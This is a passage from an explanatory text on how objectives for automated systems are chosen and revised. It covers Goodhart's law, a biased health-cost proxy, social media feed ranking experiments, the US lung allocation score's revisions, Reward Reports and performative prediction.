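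| 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | "Love" and "sad": 2 |

The first cut does not quite match the MSI points, which also date from 2018 and under which a reaction is worth five points. The two articles may describe different months, or one may describe a measure of success and the other the ranking itself.

In 2019 Facebook's data scientists confirmed that angry reactions were much more frequent on toxic posts and misinformation. Proposals that year to cut the weight given to angry reactions failed because cautious colleagues did not want to treat one emotion differently from another. Their concern was reasonable, because anger may be essential to a protest movement against a corrupt government, as one employee observed. Users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week and "like" 63 billion times. Even at five points each, angry reactions therefore supplied only about 3 per cent as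 many points as likes did, but those points went disproportionately to the worst posts.

After Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were as active as before. Facebook adjusted other signals at the same time, so this change may not explain the whole improvement. Facebook took about three years to correct the weight, though an engineer could have changed it in a day.

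### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in 1975 that a statistical relationship tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but people now apply *Goodhart's law* to any measure used as a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes four ways this breakdown happens.

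In the *regressional* variant, the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so picking the highest scores also favors errors that raise the score, even if nobody cheats. If the predicted quality of posts varies as much from error as from real differences, a post that scores four points above average will typically be only two points better than average.

The *extremal* variant occurs when a relationship holds in the ordinary range but fails outside it. A reader who spends 30 minutes on a feed probably likes it more than one who spends five minutes, but someone who spends nine hours may be unable to stop.

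In the *causal* variant, the proxy is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. For example, people who often comment on friends' posts may be happier because they have close friends. Provoking people into arguing with strangers will increase comments without giving them the close friends that may make them happier.

The *adversarial* variant involves other people with their own aims. Until September 2020, Facebook counted a comment containing only a full stop as worth 15 likes, so people who wanted a post to rank higher could type one.

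These failures need different remedies. Better measurement reduces regressional error, for example, but does little to stop someone gaming the formula. Even an accurate proxy may not be enough, since a theorem by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell shows that, under certain conditions, maximising an objective that omits something people value eventually makes them worse off.

### Health costs as a proxy for health needs

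A proxy can also be wrong from the start. A well-known case comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan, *Science*, 2019). American hospitals used commercial software to choose patients for programmes that offered extra nursing and easier appointments. The programmes were meant to help people with the greatest health needs, but the software predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Cost seemed a sensible proxy because caring for sick people costs more and insurers already had the figures.

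The researchers examined the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital. The software did not use race and predicted costs about equally well for both groups. However, Black patients generated about $1,800 a year less in costs than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had poorer access to care. They therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that qualified a patient automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. The researchers estimated that removing this gap would raise the Black share of those who qualified from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

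The researchers also trained new models on the same data, changing only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when a model predicted costs, compared with 26.7 per cent when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. An overseer who had checked only whether race was an input, or only whether the cost predictions were accurate, would have approved the software.

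The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Working with the researchers, it combined predictions of health and cost, which cut the bias by 84 per cent on their measure. Within days of publication, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, the parent company, and told it to stop using the software unless it could show that the software did not discriminate. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule requiring healthcare providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts, starting in May 2025, to find and reduce discrimination from such tools.

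### Does engagement show what people want?

Most people would agree that cost is a poor measure of sickness. Engagement is harder to dismiss as a measure of what people want, because economists have long tended to trust what people do over what they say. Someone who tells a survey that she wants more foreign news and then watches football all evening may be giving the answer that sounds respectable, or may not know her own tastes. In Twitter's own experiments, people spent more time on its ranked feed than on a chronological one, which seems to suggest that they preferred it.

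In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking people about individual tweets. They recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown, and also retrieved the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed (the chronological feed). Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from. The table gives the differences between ratings of the two feeds in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much ratings varied in the chronological feed. Researchers often call 0.2 SD a small effect and 0.5 SD a medium one.

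| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

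Overall, people liked the ranked tweets slightly more, which gives the defenders of engagement some support, but they liked the ranked political tweets less.

The researchers next built a feed from each person's stated preferences, using the ten tweets out of roughly twenty that the person had rated most worth seeing. It was less angry and less partisan than the ranked feed, and readers felt happier. But almost all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and tweets from the other side became rarer. Asking people what they want may therefore give them a calmer feed that confirms what they already think. Breaking ties between equally rated tweets in favour of the less hostile one greatly reduced hostility without adding more tweets from the reader's own side.

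Twenty tweets is a tiny pool compared with what a platform can choose from, and the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The audit also took place at a single point in time, under an algorithm that X has since replaced.

More recent evidence suggests that the kind of engagement an operator counts matters a good deal. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 Americans in autumn 2024 about their basic values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to label the values in their feeds. They compared the two rankings of values using a correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to +1 for identical ones. Posts from accounts people followed matched their values moderately well (0.30), but the algorithm tended to promote posts whose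 values were slightly opposed to theirs (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats, and a repeat of the study found no mismatch for Republicans.

Likes and reposts correlated with people's stated values in both parties, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. Replies showed almost no correlation, at −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans, probably because people often reply to object. Yet X weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like in its 2023 code, and ten times as heavily in the weights it published in August 2026. Epstein and colleagues suspect a feedback loop in which people argue with posts they dislike and the system then shows them more such posts, but they did not test this directly. Their data on personal engagement also came from only 149 people and 961 actions, few of which were replies.

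The defence of engagement therefore seems partly right. Some actions are fair evidence of what people value, but each weight in a formula that adds them up needs its own justification. Operators can also combine behaviour with surveys. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where experts from seven platforms agreed that many companies already predict survey answers and that using those predictions can help keep users. But survey answers are so scarce that engagement still dominates the ranking.

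### Experiments with other objectives

A survey about single tweets can't show how people would respond to using a different feed over time. Several teams have now tested such feeds, mostly with browser extensions that reorder posts before the user sees them, since this doesn't require the platform's permission.

*Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023) turned social scientists' measures of anti-democratic attitudes into a formula for ranking posts. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested a similar idea on X with 1,256 users in the summer before the US election. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and a browser extension moved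 posts that expressed at least four of them down the feed. After a week, participants felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale of 0 to 100, than a control group did. In a parallel trial that added such posts, participants felt 2.5 degrees colder. These estimates are uncertain, and the first effect could be as small as 0.15 degrees. Likes, reposts and time on X did not change significantly, though the trial could have missed small changes.

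Stray and colleagues ran a larger test, with 9,386 people over six months on Facebook, Reddit and X. They compared the normal feeds with five alternatives, which included favouring posts that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value, and adding news from reliable outlets. Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by 1.5 degrees. Part of this change came from people feeling less warm towards their own party, which not everyone would count as progress. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence. Participants reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with two of the five rankings.

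The same experiment gives mixed evidence about commercial cost. Average use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. In *Another algorithm is possible*, Stafford points out that engagement fell on two of the three platforms, although the title of the experiment's paper implies no sacrifice. He speculates that use rose on X because it had become so infuriating that the alternatives came as a relief. The losses are small, but a company with billions of users may still care about losing 20 seconds per user each day.

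Bluesky, a smaller network, lets outsiders build feeds, so researchers could set the whole objective themselves. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment in which William Brady and his co-authors assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. A feed that maximised engagement increased political content and moral outrage, compared with a chronological feed, by roughly 37 per cent before the election and nearly 80 per cent after it. The third feed, which gave less prominence to very frequent posters and toxic posts, reduced outrage relative to the engagement feed, and its users enjoyed Bluesky more after the election. Bluesky's users lean left, so the result may not carry over to a more divided network.

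Earlier experiments are a reason to expect less from changes to a feed. Researchers working with Meta during the 2020 election replaced ranked feeds with chronological ones, and in other trials removed reshares or showed fewer like-minded sources. They detected no effect on polarisation. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that seven weeks of algorithmic ranking raised engagement and shifted some opinions, but found no change in hostility between the parties.

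All of these trials changed the feed for only a small minority of users, so people had no reason to write their posts differently. They would have one if a platform adopted one of the new objectives for everyone. Stray and colleagues expect that to help, because people who want an audience would post more constructively. Some might instead learn which phrases a classifier labels as compassion or curiosity, much as publishers learned within a year which posts drew the comments that Facebook scored at 30 points.

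## How an objective is revised while the system is running

An objective that works at launch may stop working once people adapt to it, as publishers did to Facebook's. It may also need revision because the designers left out something people value, the evidence behind a weight was wrong, or the public changed its mind about what matters. Operators can't switch off a feed or an organ allocation system for a year to rethink its objective, so they have to revise it while the system keeps making decisions.

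### Objectives as incomplete contracts

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019) that an objective will always need revision. They compare an objective function to a contract. Economists have long accepted that a contract can't set out what each side must do in every situation. People can't foresee every situation, describing the ones they do foresee costs money, and a court can't enforce a term that depends on something it can't observe.

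One example is a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If someone leaves a vase in its path, the robot will knock it over, because it has only its written objective, which doesn't mention vases. A human worker's contract doesn't mention vases either, but she would walk around the vase because she knows what her employer would want. If they ended up in court, a judge would fill the gap in the contract in much the same way.

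According to research on contracts, when an employer can measure only part of a job, a large bonus for that part draws effort away from the rest, so a smaller bonus may work better. By the same reasoning, a feed's designers might give less weight to clicks simply because they can't measure what clicks leave out. Since no contract can cover every situation in advance, contract theorists also pay close attention to who decides when a gap appears. For an objective function, that person is whoever has the authority to revise it.

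Unlike the parties to a contract, who can usually refuse a new term, most of the people affected by an automated system never agreed to its objective and can't veto a change to it. A revision procedure therefore has to protect people who take no part in negotiating the change.

### When a partial objective destroys value

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) makes a related point with a mathematical model. The state of the world consists of L attributes, and people's overall value, U, rises with each of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. The designer writes an objective that includes only J of the L attributes, and the system gradually increases that objective.

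If the system continues until it can make no further gain, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible level, because any amount left over would tie up resources that could raise the score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell identify when this leaves people arbitrarily worse off than before the system started. Roughly, it happens when each attribute can fall so far that no achievable gain in the others makes up for the loss.

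Suppose a town council's news app has 30 places a day to divide among local politics, sport and public notices. Its value to residents is the number of places given to each, multiplied together, so a day with no notices is worth nothing. The objective, however, counts only politics and sport.

| Politics | Sport | Notices | Objective (politics + sport) | Value to residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
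| 6 | 6 | 18 | 12 | 648 |
| 8 | 8 | 14 | 16 | 896 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 12 | 12 | 6 | 24 | 864 |
| 14 | 14 | 2 | 28 | 392 |
| 15 | 15 | 0 | 30 | 0 |

The incomplete objective improves the app at first, because the app started with too many notices, but the same objective later makes the app worthless. A trial that ended at the third row would have succeeded by any measure.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can avoid this by updating the objective as the situation changes, even if they can never write down everything they value at once. In the example, a council that looked at the fourth row could see that notices had become scarce and put them into the objective in place of sport. How often the council should review the objective depends on how quickly the system changes things. If the app gets from the first row to the last in a month, an annual review would come too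 late.

The theorem applies only to a system that pushes its objective as far as resources allow. A hard constraint, such as at least eight notices a day, would stop the app well before the last row. Leaving an attribute out of the objective also does no harm if that attribute doesn't compete with the others. The remedy assumes that whoever updates the objective can tell whether things have got better or worse. In the next case, well-informed people with good data disagreed about this.

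### The lung allocation score

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for matching donated organs with patients in the United States, and a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), oversees it. When a donor's lungs become available, software ranks the compatible patients. A regional procurement organisation then offers the lungs to the patients' hospitals in that order.

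Until 2023, the software that allocates donated lungs in the United States sorted patients into classes, partly by their distance from the donor hospital, and ranked them within each class. Lungs could therefore go to a patient just inside a distance limit ahead of a more urgent patient just outside it. On 9 March 2023, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) replaced the classes with a single score out of 100, an approach it calls continuous distribution. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) lists the original weights of the factors in the score and the weights that took effect in May 2026.

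| Component | Points from March 2023 | Points from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of dying within a year without a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Difficulty of matching: blood type, antibodies and height | 15 | 14.17 |
| Priority for children and for people who once donated an organ | 25 | 23.61 |
| Placement efficiency (distance from the donor) | 10 | 15 |

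The 2023 score also counted survival over the first five years after a transplant instead of the first year, and gave it the same weight as urgency instead of half as much.

The network's lung committee, which includes transplant specialists and patients, began setting the weights with a public exercise in 2020. Participants compared the goals two at a time and said how much more important one was than the other. If people judge one goal three times as important as another, for example, it gets 75 per cent of their combined weight. The committee then used computer simulations to predict the effects of different weights. It tested weights of 10, 15 and 20 per cent for placement efficiency and chose 10.

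### A faulty simulation and its correction

People with blood type O can receive lungs only from type O donors, while type O lungs can go to patients of any blood type. The committee therefore considered giving type O patients more points. Swanner (2023) explains in *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* that it decided not to because simulations suggested that type O patients would get more transplants under every version of the score. The committee did ask for transplant figures by blood type once the score was in use.

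The first figures arrived in July 2023. Type O patients had received 276 transplants in the three months after the launch, compared with 308 in the three months before, while patients of every other blood type had received more than before. Type O patients made up about half of the waiting list, but their share of transplants had fallen from 45.8 to 35.4 per cent.

Staff at the registry that ran the simulations then found the reason. Their model had let patients receive lungs from donors of any blood type, so the extra transplants it predicted for type O patients included some that doctors could never perform. The software that ranked real patients did check compatibility, so the mistake affected only the evidence for the weights.

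The correction changed the formula that turns blood type into points. If p is the share of donors whose blood type rules them out for a patient, the original formula was

points = 5 × (100ᵖ − 1) / 99

For type O, p is about 0.5, which gives 5 × 9/99, or 0.455 points out of a possible 5. Under this formula, only people who could accept hardly any donors got most of the points, and no blood type is that restrictive. The new version rescaled p so that type O counted as 1, and used a gentler curve. Type O patients now got all 5 points, type B 2.24, type A 0.30 and type AB none. Type O's advantage over type AB became eleven times as large, even though the official weight on blood type stayed at 5 per cent.

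The committee checked the proposal using a corrected simulation, run by a team associated with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and real lists from March to July 2023, which the registry re-sorted using the new points. Both checks suggested that type O patients would receive transplants when they were less ill. The public had two weeks to comment, instead of the usual 45 days or more. The board approved the change on 22 September, and it took effect five days later, about eleven weeks after the first figures.

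*Lung Continuous Distribution* (Weiss and Weibel, 2024) compared three periods of three months each. The distances in the last row come from OPTN's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase After Modified Blood Type Rating*.

| | Before the 2023 score | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transplants for type O patients | 306 | 320 | 357 |
| Those transplants per 100 patient-years of waiting | 255 | 216 | 243 |
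| Share of type O lungs that went to type O patients | 86% | 77% | 89% |
| Median distance from donor to hospital (nautical miles) | 193 | 379 | 417 |

The correction probably helped, but the evidence is weaker than an 11.6 per cent rise in transplants suggests. The margins of error on the two later transplant rates overlap, and type O transplants were already rising month to month before the correction. The third row is stronger evidence, because the points directly affect which patients are offered type O lungs. Even after the correction, type O patients had a lower transplant rate than before March 2023. A later review, *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, finds that fewer people die on the waiting list under the new score but that type O patients are still at a disadvantage.

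The next problem was that lungs were travelling more than twice as far as they had before the 2023 score, as the last row of the table shows.

### The emergency change of November 2025

On 14 October 2025 the lung committee was discussing how to further improve access for type O patients, according to minutes from OPTN (2025). Two days later the board told it to work on distance first. HRSA had found that procurement organisations were increasingly offering organs out of order, passing over patients with higher scores, as happened with about 15 per cent of lungs in 2024. The weights a committee sets cannot help a patient whom the procurement organisation skips.

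The rise had coincided with the 2023 score. HRSA thought it happened because the first 25 places on a typical list now included patients at about 15 transplant programmes, up from about eight. Each hospital gets between half an hour and an hour to answer, and a representative of the procurement organisations told the committee that reaching the twentieth place could take more than 11 hours. Staff under time pressure might go straight to a hospital that usually says yes. HRSA's representative also said that the network faced legal claims, which were taking money away from patients.

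OPTN's minutes of 30 October list several reasons to doubt this explanation. Most skipping happened near the top of the list, when staff had contacted few hospitals. The time between the first and last electronic offers had fallen since 2023. The procurement representative said that, in their experience, many cases came from time limits set by donors' families and hospitals, or from transplant programmes that accepted lungs and turned them down just before surgery. Changing the points for distance would do little about either cause. The committee wanted to introduce efficiency measures the board had already approved, such as filters that stop hospitals from receiving offers they would never accept, and to investigate the few organisations responsible for most of the skipping. It opposed any change to the score that was likely to increase deaths on the waiting list.

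On 17 November the committee looked at simulations of three new curves for distance. Twelve members voted to keep the score unchanged and continue monitoring, and OPTN's minutes record no votes for any of the curves. The vice chair then asked which curve they would choose if they had to. Nine picked the second curve with a weight of 15 per cent, and three abstained. In the simulation, that option cut the typical journey by about 100 nautical miles and the number of programmes in the first 25 places from 16 to 14. Deaths rose slightly, by less than the margin of error. Children might receive slightly fewer transplants, as might short patients, who are more often women.

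Three days later the board voted 30 to 2 to adopt the fallback option as an emergency action. By then, skipping had fallen close to its pre-2023 level, according to OPTN's summary of the meeting. Board members discussed whether that would last once people stopped watching so closely. They also considered other organs, because work on similar scores for them had paused. The network's executive committee later described the change as a response to an HRSA directive (OPTN, 2026).

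The board's case was reasonable, because good behaviour under scrutiny may not last and the predicted increase in deaths was small and uncertain. But the committee's request for three to six more months of data was also reasonable. If skipping had stayed low, the board would have learned that it could solve the problem without taking points away from the sickest patients.

### Two patients under the old and new scores

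Readers can use the published formulas to calculate how the change affects particular patients. Suppose patient A is at a hospital 1,000 nautical miles from the donor, patient B is 100 miles away, and A has 6 more points than B, excluding points for distance.

The old score used two curves, each of which gave up to 5 points for closeness. A gets 3.78 and 3.40 points from them, or 7.18 in total, and B gets 4.59 and 4.25, or 8.84. B gains 1.66 points on A, so A stays ahead by 4.34.

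The new score uses one curve worth up to 15 points. Over distances d from 400 to 1,000 nautical miles, it is

points = 15 × (0.85 − 0.6 × (d − 400) / 600)

A therefore gets 15 × 0.25, or 3.75 points. B, at 100 miles, is on another part of the curve and gets 15 × 0.88, or 13.20. All other points shrink to 85/90 of their old value, which reduces A's advantage on them from 6 to 5.67. B gets 9.45 more points than A for distance, so it now leads by 3.78 overall.

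| | Old distance curves | New distance curve |
|---|---|---|
| **Weight of 10%** | A leads by 4.34 | B leads by 0.30 |
| **Weight of 15%** | A leads by 3.18 | B leads by 3.78 |

The new curve would have put B ahead even at the old weight, whereas raising the weight without changing the curve would have left A comfortably ahead. Anyone told only that the weight on distance had gone "from 10 to 15 per cent" would have missed the larger part of the change. To outrank B, A used to need 1.7 more points than B for everything else, and it now needs 10 more on the same scale.

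The new curve also weakens the 2023 correction. Type O's full advantage over type AB is now 4.72 points, and a patient loses that much by being 715 rather than 400 nautical miles from the donor. Under the old curves, the patient would have lost about 0.6 points. The registry's representative had warned the committee that the change might reduce the value of the points for patients who are hard to match. The new curve is almost flat between 100 and 400 miles, so it makes little difference among patients at those distances.

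### Objections, and what the board has done since

The new score took effect on 7 May 2026, 24 weeks after the emergency vote. In February, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) asked the network whether there would be a comment period, and complained that the board had acted without clearly telling patients or giving hospitals guidance. The public comment period did not open until 20 May, and it closed on 3 July.

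Many of the comments are nearly identical. The foundation's appeal for comments, *Protect Fair Lung Transplant Allocation* (2026), offered a letter endorsed by 17 patient groups and a tool for submitting it in under a minute. Repeated copies of such a letter show that a group is well organised, but they add no evidence to the first. The main complaints were that the board had overruled its specialists without a clinical reason, and that it had acted first and planned to look for problems afterwards.

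The comment from the Association of Organ Procurement Organizations, which OPTN published with the others, is more telling because the association's members skip patients themselves. The association supported the aim of offering organs in order but asked the board to send the change back for a full round of modelling. It thought the board was treating a symptom and that late refusals were an important cause. It also pointed out that procurement organisations sometimes skip patients to avoid wasting an organ, and that 11,345 organs recovered in 2025 were never transplanted. It objected to judging the change mainly by deaths, since patients can be worse off in other ways.

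The emergency resolution lasts for 12 months from its effective date, until May 2027, unless the board adopts, amends or replaces it after considering the comments. OPTN's agendas for the board's next two regular meetings, on 16 July and 20 August 2026, include no item on the lung score.

### What a revision procedure needs

The two lung revisions suggest what an operator should settle before it has to change an objective in a hurry.

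A monitoring plan needs a *trigger*, meaning a result that obliges someone to reconsider. In 2023 the committee found the blood type problem quickly because it had asked for figures by blood type in advance. The plan for the 2026 change is more detailed, with monthly figures, fuller reports every three months and breakdowns by age, height, blood type and region, but it sets no level at which the board must act. The board could have resolved, for example, that if the transplant rate for short patients fell by a tenth over six months, the old curve would return unless the board voted otherwise. Deaths alone would make a poor trigger. The registry's representative told the committee that deaths are too rare to show a clear change quickly, and that patients who wait longer may survive but be much sicker when they get a transplant.

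Someone must also have the authority to decide. How much travel and disorder to accept for the sake of sicker patients isn't a purely medical question, so the board's overruling of specialists was not in itself wrong. But a board that overrules a twelve-vote recommendation should explain which of the committee's facts or priorities it rejects. HRSA's role makes the decision harder to follow. Its representative told the committee that HRSA would not choose the policy, but that the problem needed attention soon.

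Larger changes should have stronger evidence behind them. Simulations are indispensable because no one can test a score on future patients, but the 2021 error shows how much can depend on one faulty assumption. Checking the 2023 correction by a second method took only a little time. In 2025 the board set a deadline that, by its own account, limited the modelling.

*Notice* gives people a chance to find mistakes and prepare. An *emergency route* lets the operator act before giving notice, which makes sense when delay is likely to do more harm than a rushed decision. The 2025 change is a poor example of this because the emergency route took 168 days from the vote, long enough for three 45-day comment periods. In 2023, the ordinary route took 34 days from the start of public comment to the new points taking effect.

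If an emergency rule has an *expiry date*, its supporters must win a second vote to keep it, whereas otherwise its opponents would have to persuade the board to repeal it. The second vote is only worthwhile if people know more by then. HRSA's representative expected the first reliable results about two months after a change, and the comment period closed 57 days after this change. In June, staff were still building the public charts that would show skipping by type of organ, according to a summary from OPTN (2026). People were commenting on much the same simulations that the committee had seen in November, although the board will have real results before the rule expires.

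Finally, there should be a record precise enough for an outsider to reconstruct the change. The board's resolution raises the weight to 15 per cent but doesn't mention the new curve. The policy paper explains that the board adopted both changes, and it prints the formulas, but someone who read only the resolution would calculate that patient A was still ahead.

### Reward Reports

Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues designed Reward Reports to provide this kind of record for systems that learn. Developers already publish "model cards", short documents that describe what one version of a trained model is for and how well it performed in tests. A Reward Report is meant to be updated for as long as the system runs, with a new entry whenever the objective or the system changes in an important way.

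The template has six parts. The first identifies the system's owner and how to contact them. The second gives the system's purpose, the measures in its objective, the oversight metrics left out of the objective, and the known failure modes. The third covers the institutions around the system, including who has a stake in it and how someone can seek redress. The fourth explains how the system works and what data it uses. The fifth describes the tests and how far to trust them. The sixth, on maintenance, states how often the operator will review the report, which events will prompt an earlier review, and what has changed so far.

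That list of changes, the changelog, is the most useful part for revision because it lets a reader compare what the operator expected with what happened. Entries for the lung score could look like this:

| In force | Change | Reason | Expected result | Next decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 September 2023 | Type O points raised from 0.455 to 5 | Simulation had ignored blood type compatibility | More transplants for type O patients | Yearly monitoring reports |
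| 7 May 2026 | Distance weight raised from 10% to 15%, with a steeper curve beyond 400 nautical miles | Procurement organisations were skipping patients | Journeys about 100 miles shorter, fewer programmes near the top of the list, less skipping | Expires in May 2027 unless the board adopts it |

If skipping stays low but journeys are no shorter, the second entry would tell a later board that closer scrutiny probably deserves the credit.

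Gilbert and colleagues filled in the template for several systems themselves, including MovieLens, a film recommender that university researchers have run since the 1990s. No large commercial operator appears to have adopted it. Companies have little reason to do so voluntarily, since a full report would reveal their commercial priorities and give critics a list of known failures. Publishing code is a partial substitute. Mick noticed from X's published code that it had changed its weight on "not interested", but he could see only the old and new numbers, with no explanation of the change or prediction of its effect.

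### How often to revise

The incomplete-contract view and the theorem both support frequent revision, and there are many examples of delay causing harm, such as Facebook taking three years to stop rewarding angry reactions. But revision also has drawbacks that the theorem doesn't account for.

People plan around rules. If a transplant hospital hired staff and arranged flights to collect lungs from far away because the 2023 score favoured that, a change to the score may waste part of the investment. If the hospital expects another change next year, it may not invest at all. Economists have the same worry about contracts that are too easy to renegotiate. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller wrote in *The Morality of Law* (1964) that one way to fail at making law is to change rules so often that people can't use them to guide their conduct. Changing rules may also reduce compliance for a while.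 One member of the lung committee observed that compliance dipped temporarily in HRSA's graphs whenever the network changed its policy for any organ, perhaps because staff needed time to adjust.

Frequent changes also make it harder to learn from each one. The network's analysts now have to compare five periods since 2021, each with a different policy or level of scrutiny. The period before the latest change lasted nine months, a short time for measuring deaths among small groups of patients.

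Revision attracts lobbying too. Moving 5 points towards distance helps some patients and hospitals and hurts others, and each knows roughly whether it gains or loses. If the weights are always open to change, the groups with the time and money to keep arguing will tend to win out over patients who are too ill to organise. A fixed schedule limits this, because everyone knows when to take part and no one has to watch the board every month.

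A sensible compromise is to correct factual errors as soon as someone finds them and to reconsider priorities at set intervals, perhaps every two or three years. The 2023 revision was clearly a factual correction. The committee had always meant to help patients who were hard to match, but because of a programming mistake it was wrong about how to do so.

People can present a change in priorities as a correction. The network called both revisions "corrections" in its monitoring plan, even though the 2025 revision moved points from medical need to distance. One test is whether the people who set the original weights would have chosen differently if they had known the new facts. In 2023 the lung committee itself proposed the change. In 2025 its members saw HRSA's figures on skipped patients and still preferred to keep the existing weights.

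## How the system's own decisions change its data

The lung committee found its blood type error within months because hospitals report what happens to every patient on the waiting list, including those who never receive lungs. Few operators have such complete records. A lender learns about repayment only from people it lent to, and the operator of a feed learns about reactions only to posts the feed showed. The operator then trains the next version of the system on data that the current version's decisions helped to select or change.

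### Predictions that alter the outcome

Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt formalized this problem mathematically in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is *performative* if acting on it changes the outcome being predicted. The congested shortcut in Los Gatos is an example, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, uses a similar one. Other performative predictions are self-fulfilling. A lender that expects someone to default may charge her more interest, as *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes, and the higher payments can make default more likely.

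Operators usually deal with changing data by retraining. Whether that works depends on how strongly the outcome responds to the predictions. In the simplest case, a system predicts one average, and the true average is 10 plus 0.5 times the last prediction. If the system starts by predicting 0, the operator observes an average of 10 and retrains it to predict 10. The average then rises to 15, and further rounds give 17.5, 18.75 and values ever closer to 20. A prediction of 20 would need no further retraining, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 is 20.

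Perdomo and colleagues call this a *performatively stable point*, meaning a model that is the best fit to the data its own use produces. In symbols, let θ (theta) be the model's settings, D(θ) the data that appear once the operator uses those settings, and ℓ(z; θ) the error on one observation z. A stable point θ* satisfies

θ* = argmin_θ E_{z∼D(θ*)} [ℓ(z; θ)]

Here E means "average" and argmin means "the value that makes this smallest". The data depend on θ*, not θ, so the formula compares different models on the same data.

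Three quantities determine whether retraining gets there. The first, ε, is the most the data can move when the settings change by one unit. The second, β, measures how quickly the slope of the error changes as the data or settings change. The third, m, measures how sharply the error curves upwards away from its minimum. If the error is smooth and curved in this way, retraining converges to a single stable point whenever

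ε < m/β

and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/m. For squared error, m and β are equal, so the condition is simply that ε is below 1. In the example ε is 0.5, and the distance from 20 halves each time.

With a factor of 1.2 instead of 0.5, the predictions go 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 and keep growing. With a factor of −1.2, as might happen if drivers overreact to route predictions, the predictions swing back and forth by increasing amounts. Retraining more often would only make either problem develop faster.

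A stable point may still be a bad one. Suppose that 10 per cent of a lender's customers would default at the ordinary interest rate, and that for each percentage point of defaults the lender predicts, it charges more interest, which raises the actual default rate by half a point. If a default counts as 1 and a repayment as 0, the average squared error is as follows.

| Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Average squared error |
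|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 10% | 15% | 0.13 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.16 |

Only the last row is stable. Its prediction is exactly right on average, so an overseer who compared predicted and actual defaults would approve it. But the lender's own pricing causes half of those defaults, and the lender's error is larger than if it had predicted no defaults. Retraining can't reveal this, because each round fits the model to the latest default rate as if that rate depended only on the borrowers.

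*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) describes an even more misleading case, in which existing users behave as the model predicts while the wider population does the opposite. The paper also proves a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it.

*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (De Unánue and Sobrino, 2026) argues that looking for a stable point is the wrong response. De Unánue and Sobrino draw on fifteen years of work on government systems to argue that staff, institutions and the public keep changing along with the model. For example, when a clinic contacts HIV patients it predicts will stop attending, the contact becomes part of the histories used to train its next model. They would compare such a system with what the organisation did before and keep adjusting it. That seems right for a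 clinic, where nobody could measure ε once and rely on it for years. The condition is still a useful warning, because an operator that bases larger decisions on a prediction makes ε larger.

The effect can also be close to zero. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo et al., 2023) analyzes a decade of data from the state's schools. The state's software was good at ranking pupils by their risk of dropping out, but the researchers couldn't rule out that its warnings had no effect on graduation. An operator therefore needs to measure the response to its predictions instead of assuming one.

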